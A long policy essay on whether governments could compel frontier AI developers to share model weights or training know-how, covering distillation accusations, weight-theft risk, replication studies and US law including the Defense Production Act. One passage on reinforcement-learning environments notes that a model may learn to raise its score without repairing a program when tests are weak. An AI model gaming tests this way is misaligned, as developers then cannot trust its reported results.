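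Anthropic said it caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own users to Claude without telling those users, and of training its Kimi models on the answers.

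Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and China's commerce ministry said that such accusations had no factual or legal basis. After American officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). It had linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

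OpenAI and Anthropic have the account records, so they are well placed to know that somebody collected answers on this scale. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and no outsider has published a check of the records. Even if every count is right, we can't infer from the number of exchanges how much the competitors' models improved.

### How much ability does distillation transfer?

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller Qwen models made by Alibaba. Epoch AI collected the results. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

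| Model | Parameters used for each word | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model nearly matched R1's score on MATH but scored almost a third lower than R1 on the other two tests. A competitor that reported only the MATH score would make its copy look much better than it was. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the whole field for this kind of reporting and argues that researchers should report which abilities a distilled model has lost.

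Distillation doesn't always help. In a small experiment, *DistillGuard* (2026) distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into a model half its size. The smaller model scored 67.8% on a set of MATH problems, against 68.4% before distillation. When the experimenters trained it on answers with the reasoning removed, its score fell to 31.4%. That drop may be why the companies accused of distillation worked so hard to extract reasoning, and it suggests that hiding the reasoning is a useful defence. But the larger model was far weaker than a frontier model, and both models came from the same family, so the smaller one may have had little to learn.

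Epoch estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. The company still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, and needs the systems to run it. Distillation therefore lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without its developers' cooperation, but the company learns little about how they built it.

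### Each copy is another place to steal from

Sharing Curtiss's plans with a second aircraft factory gave spies another place to steal them from, but a spy would still have needed a factory to build the aircraft. Someone who stole the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need only a couple of servers to run it. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take a little over three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

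Suppose each company that holds the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The 2% is invented, since nobody has a reliable figure. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 2% with one holder, nearly 10% with five, and about 18% with ten. The real increase could be larger, because an order to share would presumably send the weights to companies with less experience guarding them. If a single holder had to share the weights with one company that had a 10% chance of theft, the yearly risk would rise from 2% to about 12%.

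The theft of a developer's weights cannot be undone. AISI describes the release of open weights as permanent, because people can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody can monitor. Publishing stolen weights would have the same effect.

But stolen weights also give a thief little advantage once open models match them. Most of the security risk of a handover therefore comes in the same months as most of the competitive gain. A government that waited half a year before ordering a handover would greatly reduce the danger, but the recipient would get a model not much better than one it could download for free.

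The danger during those months could be serious. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards, and a theft would shorten that time. Models behind the frontier can already do serious damage. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

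If the recipient only needs to use the model, the developer could keep the weights and let the recipient use the model over the internet. The recipient would have less privacy and less freedom to change the model, but there would be no second copy to steal. Handing over the weights makes more sense when the recipient needs to run the model on an isolated network, or to study or alter it in ways the developer's service doesn't allow.

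## How much of the skill of building the next model is unwritten?

A company that received a developer's weights would soon have to build a better model itself, because free models would catch up with the copied one within months. A training recipe would help, but jhallard writes that frontier developers have no well-defined recipe for producing advanced models. He says that staff choose settings under time pressure and partly by instinct, that experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and that a good deal depends on luck.

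He is only one former insider, but we can partly check his account against the records a few developers have published of how they trained a model, and against other researchers' attempts to rebuild published results.

### What developers decide between models

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model is tiny by frontier standards, but many of the decisions were the same kind that developers make when building frontier models.

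One is the data mixture, or how much of the training text comes from each source. Intuition is a poor guide here. Training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like ideal material, and the playbook attributes this to their narrow academic style. Hugging Face tried a recommendation to make a quarter of the text computer code, but the model did worse on English tests, so the company cut the share to 10%. The first stage of training used 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics.

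Developers can't afford to test every choice on a full-sized model, so they run small experiments first. In most of its tests of SmolLM3's design, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took eight chips about a day and a half. It trained the final model on 11 trillion tokens. In the company's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers have to judge how far to trust each result.

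Developers of reasoning models also have to choose reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks whose results are scored automatically. For example, the model might have to repair a program, which is then scored by running tests on it. If the tests are weak, the model may learn to raise its score without repairing the program. If the tasks are so hard that the model never succeeds, it learns nothing.

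The outcome of these decisions is easy to write down, and Hugging Face publishes its settings files, but the team's reasons for believing one experiment and ignoring another are harder to record. The playbook calls training "learning-by-doing" and argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains every year. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

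### Meta's training log

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model it had built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta took most of the model's design and settings from OpenAI's 2020 paper. The project therefore partly tested whether a capable company could build a comparable model from a published account.

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Meta took more than 100 machines out of service. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job ran only 52% to 59% of the time.

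The training also went wrong. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, should fall as training continues, but several times it shot up. The team learned to go back to an earlier saved copy, lower the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) and carry on. It chose which copy to restart from by checking two internal measurements for signs that the run was still healthy. It also tried a different training algorithm, but switched back when that one soon stopped making progress. OpenAI's paper gave settings for a successful run but didn't explain how to recover from these failures.

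Meta still managed to roughly reproduce GPT-3. Without worked examples in the prompt, its OPT-175B model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, though it fell further behind when the prompt included examples. A strong company with enough chips could thus use a published paper to reproduce a frontier model about two years later, without the original developer's help.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also releasing its development notes and full day-to-day log, so that later teams wouldn't have to rediscover the same remedies. Some of this knowledge has since become course material. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, August 2026), a lecture for a training programme at Argonne, a US national laboratory, taught crash recovery and automatic restarts. The economists who think most tacit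 knowledge is merely unwritten would expect this. But each new generation of chips and models can fail in new ways, and the first team to meet a failure can't learn the remedy from a course.

### The bug that made Hugging Face start again

Hugging Face had trained several models before SmolLM3, but it still ran into unexpected problems during the full run. Within hours, training slowed sharply because the storage system kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to make room for other files. The team copied the data onto every machine, but the slowdowns continued. It then found that its data-loading software built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short experiments had never exposed the problem. The replacement software caused another problem because it read long files in order, so one bad file could fill a whole batch.

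For two days after those repairs, the loss fell and the logs showed no sign of a problem. Then, after a trillion tokens of training, the new model did worse on tests than the company's previous model had at the same stage, although the previous model had little more than half as many parameters.

The team had already tested nearly everything else it had changed, so it suspected the way it divided the model between chips. The chips holding different parts of the model had all started from the same random numbers, when each should have had its own. The team found the error within a day, fixed it with a few lines of code, and restarted the run.

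Once known, this bug is as easy to write down as the length of the wire in Collins's laser. Finding it was harder, because the team needed test scores saved from the middle of an earlier run and had to know which parts of the system it had already ruled out. A competitor that received only the finished recipe would get the corrected code without those records. A disclosure order would have to list them separately, and even then they would be of limited help with the next bug.

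Explaining this know-how to outsiders takes a lot of effort, even for a company that wants them to learn. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that an earlier manual, on training across many chips, took more than six months of work and a year of computing time, and drew on over 4,000 experiments.

### Can anyone rebuild a result from the paper?

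OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the results into 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent in the main test scored 21%.

Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours of work, against about 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. The people and the model both had a list of clarifications from each paper's authors, because the papers alone left too much open. The human score probably reflects speed more than what a paper leaves out, since Starace and colleagues expected each paper to take an expert at least several days.

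People with more time do better. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The paper also reports its own test, from September 2026, in which four AI agents tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers, grouped by what the original authors had released.

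| What the agent received besides the paper | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Reproduction succeeds less often when authors release less, which suggests that code contains a lot that papers omit. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different papers, and those published without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The papers also left out basic facts, with only 20 of the 100 giving enough information to read off how much computing the chosen experiment needed.

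The agents in the first row had all the information, so missing information can't explain their failures. Many stopped too soon. Across all three groups, failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget, and the most common mistake was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A careful engineer would avoid that mistake, and a stronger agent might too. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

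*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of frontier agents on 93 tasks from 12 areas of science. The best configuration earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. Agents often built and ran a plausible model, but were weakest at checking whether the outcome supported the claim. Agents seem to find it hard to decide which results to trust, even when somebody has written down the method.

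### Repeating DeepSeek's reasoning method

Replications of DeepSeek's R1 come closer to what a frontier developer would have to disclose. Within days of R1's release in January 2025, a group at Berkeley used the published training method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles, reproducing the method's basic effect for about $30 of computing.

Matching DeepSeek's results took longer. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 30 on the AIME mathematics test, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for a model of the same kind. They concluded that DeepSeek's paper had probably left out important details, and worked out their own. Among other changes, they dropped questions that the model always or never answered correctly, since those taught it nothing, and loosened a limit that had been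 making its answers too alike. By March they had reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they published their code and data.

The unwritten part of DeepSeek's method was therefore worth 17 points on this test, and an able competitor recovered it in about two months. ByteDance knew from the start which approach worked and what score to aim for, so a competitor might take much longer to close the gap when a developer publishes nothing.

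### Does the skill move with people?

A competitor can also hire someone who already knows the method, which is unusually easy in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop a person from working in a lawful profession or business, with a few exceptions, such as for someone who sells a company. A 2024 amendment extended this to agreements signed in other states. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco can therefore resign and join Anthropic the following week. The engineer still can't take files or reveal trade secrets, but xAI's failed suit against OpenAI showed that an employer has little recourse when an employee only leaves for a competitor.

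The rule is different in London, where Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete terms of up to a year. After a year away, much of what a researcher knows about current methods will be out of date. A government that wanted know-how to spread could ban such terms, which would be far simpler than ordering one company to teach another.

Anthropic is the best evidence that people take the skill with them when they leave a company. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021, and it released its first Claude model in 2023. They needed no licence from OpenAI, but they had to raise a great deal of money for chips.

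Meta's experience is harder to interpret. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors, with pay packages that jhallard estimates at dozens of millions of dollars. In the spring of 2026, he wrote that Meta still hadn't regained a place among the top American developers. He thinks a team's success depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders and resources, which a company can't recreate by hiring people individually.

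He cites no scores for this, and he was judging early. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, only in April 2026, about nine months after most of the hiring. A later version, Muse Spark 1.2, did best of the four agents in RECLAIM on papers without code, reproducing five of 33. But the other three were open-weight models, so the result doesn't show how far Meta was from OpenAI or Anthropic. A fair check would compare all three companies' newest models on the same version of one index, because the indexes' tests change and the same score may mean different things on different versions.

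Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If Meta is still behind, it may have hired the wrong people or given them too little time. If it has caught up, its enormous data centres may have contributed as much as its recruits.

### What a recipe is worth without computing power

Know-how and computing power are easy to confuse because developers gain much of their know-how by running experiments. Hugging Face published a breakdown of the computing time used for SmolLM3, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).

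| Use | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 | 63% |
| Experiments | 115,200 | 26% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |

The whole project cost a little under $900,000 in computing at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use. A company that received the complete recipe could save at most 37% of that, or about $320,000, by skipping the experiments and avoiding the bug, but it would still have to pay for the main run.

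The saving would be much larger at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to final training runs for released models. A recipient could avoid many of the experiments behind the current model, but it would need a research budget comparable to OpenAI's to build the next one.

Even with a perfect recipe, a company with too few chips can't copy a model before its successor arrives. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²³ calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴, or 15 times as many. Hugging Face's main training run for SmolLM3 took about 30 days on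 384 chips. At the same efficiency, those chips would need about 450 days to train Kimi K2, assuming nothing went wrong. Moonshot announced K2's successor, Kimi K3, about a year after releasing K2, so a company that started its copy when K2 came out would finish months after the K3 announcement.

### Is automation writing the skill down?

Developers increasingly let AI agents run their experiments. An engineer may notice something odd on a graph, change a setting and never mention it, but when an agent makes such a change, the logs can preserve every command it ran and the results it got back. An order to disclose experiment records would therefore capture more of the work than it would have a few years ago.

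By Anthropic's own measure, the R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. The share of work Claude leads could also rise quickly while a few people still make the hardest decisions. Salunkhe and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their researchers as letting models run experiments while still judging for themselves which results to trust.

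In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on that harder part by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit the weakness at validation that Wu and colleagues found.

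AI may also be able to put human skill into words by studying what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide for responding to pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 examples of mistakes, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and asked it to work out how the experts were thinking. They then gave each guide to a separate group of about 90 inexperienced tutors. On a ten-point scale, tutors with the interview-based guide scored about 0.4 points below the experts, while tutors with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

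The replies improved mainly in tone and were not reliably more useful. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, which the guide from the interviews had included only as one of ten options. The tutors could easily have stated this advice, so the model seems to have recovered a habit whose importance they had overlooked. Collins described this as one kind of tacit knowledge.

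A developer could try the same method on its researchers' messages, code reviews and experiment logs. This would be much harder than with tutoring, where GPT-4o had hundreds of short examples, each with the expert's answer. A developer makes only a few large training runs a year, and it may not learn for months whether a decision was right.

jhallard expects automation to make developers less dependent on their staff, though he thinks nobody yet knows whether it can replace the core researchers. It also changes what a weights file is worth. In the past, a copy of a model contained almost none of its developer's skill at building models. If Claude can lead a quarter of the work on its successor, a company with a copy of Claude has some of that skill too, including parts that nobody has written down. It would still need the chips to run the experiments, and researchers good enough to reject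 the results that Kirgis's agents produced.

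## Could a government lawfully compel frontier AI developers to share?

No current US law clearly lets the government order OpenAI to hand its weights or training recipe to Anthropic. The government can use anybody's patent, make a company put defence orders first, and demand information for its own use. It also has some power over computing hardware. These powers come from separate laws, most of which Congress wrote with patents and factories in mind.

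### Using a patent without permission

The simplest of these powers is the government's right under 28 U.S.C. 1498 to use any patented invention. The owner can't stop this use and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its consent. Congress added full protection for contractors in July 1918, after a Supreme Court decision had left them open to patent suits. If it had done so two years earlier, the army and navy would have needed an aircraft pool much less.

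Officials can also use section 1498 as a threat. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary suggested he might buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by almost half.

Under this law, a defence contractor could use Google's transformer patents to build a model for the government, but couldn't rely on the law when selling the same model to the public. A companion provision covers copyright, so a contractor could also copy a developer's code if the government already had it. But neither provision covers trade secrets or makes a developer hand over files.

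### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its strongest part, Title I, lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and perform them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

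President Trump used this power in March 2020 to press General Motors into making ventilators. GM had never made one, but Ventec, a small manufacturer, had already agreed to teach it how, and together they delivered 30,000 by the end of August. Title I could require GM to do the work, but Ventec shared its know-how voluntarily.

The act's definition of "materials" includes products and "technical information or services ancillary to the use" of them. This definition would help a government that had bought a model and needed instructions for running it. It fits a training recipe badly, because a recipe is for making a model rather than using one.

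Commerce Department regulations also normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for itself and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer could cite these exceptions to refuse an order for its closed weights or training recipes. But the department can direct otherwise, so an administration might bypass the exceptions and leave a court to decide how far the statute itself extends.

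Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute applies this condition to controls on a material's general distribution, so an order aimed at one company might not need it. Model weights are hard to call scarce because copying them costs almost nothing. Chips and data centres are scarce, so Title I may be better suited to moving computing power between companies than to moving knowledge.

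The original act went further, letting the president requisition property needed for defence under Title II and pay for it afterwards. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, along with other significant powers in the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) notes. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would need a statute that allowed it to take a developer's weights today.

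### Information for the government's own use

Section 705 of the DPA lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and question people under oath. This power comes closest to covering training recipes and experiment records. But the government can use it only to administer or enforce the act, which includes studying whether industry can meet defence needs.

In 2023, President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Companies had to disclose who held the weights and how they were protected, but didn't have to hand over copies. President Trump has since rescinded the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* that Biden's order makes it harder for a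 company to claim that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, though he adds that this doesn't make every demand lawful.

The government must keep confidential information secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. That exception might let officials pass one developer's recipe to another, but Congress designed section 705 to inform the government, and the first developer would sue. Questioning researchers under oath would work badly if officials, like Collins's laser builders, didn't know what to ask.

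### The nearest thing to a pool

Section 708 is the part of the DPA most like the 1917 pool. It lets companies make voluntary agreements, with the president's approval, to help provide for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes how it applied to the COVID-19 response, where competing suppliers might otherwise have worried about antitrust law.

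Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The U.S. Congress tightened the conditions in 1991. The company must prove that the president or a delegate authorised the agreement and actively supervised it. The defence fails if the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The attorney general reviews an agreement before it takes effect, rather than afterwards as in 1917.

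The government used this section again in June 2026, for munitions makers. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who wanted companies to work together on "nasty issues in the supply chain". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the move took nine months to prepare.

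An AI agreement could cover weights, recipes, test results or staff exchanges, because section 708 doesn't limit members to sharing patents. But OpenAI could decline to join, or join and share very little.

| Power | What it reaches most easily | What it doesn't clearly reach | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1498 | Patents, and copyright in code the government already has | Weights, recipes, any secret file | The government and its contractors |
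| DPA Title I | Products and services a developer already sells, and computing capacity | Closed weights and training recipes | Whoever the order names |
| DPA section 705 | Reports, records and sworn answers | A transfer to a competitor | The government |
| DPA section 708 | Anything the members agree to share | Anything they don't | The members |

### How long the powers last

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Its main powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December. The new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September.

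Congress had not agreed on anything further by 3 December. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap that would run until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The last stopgap renewed the DPA, so the next one may well do the same. If it doesn't, Title I will lapse and the government will lose its power to give orders. It will keep its power to approve a pool under section 708, which U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts from the expiry date.

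In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies quite easily, which weakens this restriction, but it would at least stop an official from using Title I in an ordinary contract dispute.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

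The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA in such a dispute in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted its terms by that Friday.

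Rozenshtein argues that the legality of the threat depends on what the Pentagon was demanding. It most likely wanted the existing model without the contract's restrictions, and he calls the law on that contested. The government could say it was ordering a product that Anthropic already sold, and that only the terms were in dispute. Anthropic could reply that it had never offered unrestricted use of Claude.

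The details of the DPA help Anthropic a little. The Commerce regulations normally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. The U.S. Code bars suppliers from giving priority orders worse terms than comparable orders, but Anthropic wasn't discriminating against the Pentagon if it imposed similar limits on its other customers. Still, a court might decide that a company can't use its standard terms to escape a statute written to override its preferences.

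The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself, which Rozenshtein considers the more extreme possibility. Anthropic would have had to make something new, with its engineers choosing the data and judging the results. A steel mill ordered to roll armour plate before car panels only has to change the order of its work, because it already makes both.

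Neither demand would have required Anthropic to give Claude's weights to another company. An order to share them with OpenAI would go even further beyond a priority contract, because Anthropic would have to supply a competitor rather than a customer.

No court ruled on the DPA, because after Anthropic refused, the government tried to exclude it as a supplier instead. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

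| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld it, 2–1 |

The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. It held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, even if Anthropic had no bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment, but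 the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Anthropic argued similarly when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to one, but he based this on only three major cases since 2018.

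The outcome shows both the power and the limits of a dominant customer. Because of the exclusion, Anthropic lost government business and contractors became wary of Claude, but the Pentagon gained no weights or methods. It ended up with less access to Claude than it had before the dispute, whereas condemning the Wright patent in 1917 would have let other factories use the patented invention.

The ruling might also be more useful for forcing developers to change their terms than for forcing them to share. Withholding a training recipe from a competitor doesn't change how the delivered product works, so it is hard to describe as manipulation.

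### Would an order to share be a taking?

Even if Congress clearly authorised an order to share, the Constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation for any private property the order took for public use. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell a product. A 1978 law let the agency disclose much of this data and use it to assess competitors' applications. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, and that an owner loses this property when the government discloses the secret or lets others use it. But the result depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

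| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Was disclosure or use a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise |
| After September 1978 | Only limited protection, with clear notice of how EPA could use the data | No |

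A government could try to use this distinction by announcing that anyone who sells a new frontier model must share its training recipe, and then arguing that developers who then sell one have accepted the condition. This argument would be much harder to make for existing models, which developers built without such a warning.

The Supreme Court has since made this approach riskier. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A court would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is dangerous enough to be treated like those pesticides. Evidence of danger would help the government, at least if sharing how the model was built had some connection to reducing that danger.

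A secret can lose value without becoming public. If OpenAI gave a recipe to Anthropic in confidence, OpenAI would lose its advantage over one of its closest competitors. In *Monsanto*, the agency's use of data to approve a competitor's product could be a taking even if the competitor never saw the data.

### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

xAI is testing how much disclosure it takes to violate the Constitution. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The summary has to cover matters such as the sources of the data, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak.

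In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would make it reveal any. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed partly for a similar reason.

The decision is a poor guide to how a court would treat an order to share a full training recipe. A developer can satisfy AB 2013 with a fairly general summary, but a recipe is useful to a competitor only if it is specific. The more an order helped competitors, the easier it would be for the developer to prove that it had lost a secret. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish.

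### What would the government have to pay?

Courts usually award fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. They look at what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. That value is difficult to estimate for a training recipe because nobody openly sells one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer spent $2 billion on a model and expects $4 billion in profit in the months before free models catch up.

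| What the government does | Developer's likely loss |
|---|---|
| Gives the weights to a public laboratory that sells nothing | $100 million in licence fees |
| Gives them to a competitor that takes a quarter of the profit | $1 billion |
| Publishes them | Nearly $4 billion |

The same file could therefore cost the government $100 million or $4 billion, depending on who receives it and what they may do with it. Paying the $2 billion development cost would be far too much in the first case and far too little in the last. The government could pay less by limiting how the recipient uses the weights, but each limit would reduce the technology's spread.

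There is some precedent for compensating a company for business it loses in this way. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner couldn't serve its customers. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that compensation could include the value of the lost business as well as rent for the building.

An AI law could copy the pesticide law's procedure for setting payment, which is cheaper than a lawsuit. A competitor that relies on another company's data has to offer to pay for it, and if the two can't agree, an arbitrator sets the amount. The Supreme Court upheld this system in 1985. Arbitrators would find it much harder, though, to value a training recipe than a set of toxicity tests, whose cost appears in the company's accounts.

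Even if the government offered compensation, a court could block an order that no statute allowed, as the Supreme Court did with Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A developer that objected only to the price would normally have to hand over its property and sue for payment.

### Speech and work

A developer would also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Several federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, although they allow the government to regulate what the code does. It is unsettled whether model weights also count as speech. Weights are harder to defend as expression than code is, for the same reason that copyright may not cover them. Sending a confidential copy to a competitor also doesn't make the developer express any message.

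An order to retrain a model raises a stronger objection, because the developer would have to decide what its model will and won't say. The closest precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and Apple argued that this compelled it to speak. The government withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never ruled on that argument.

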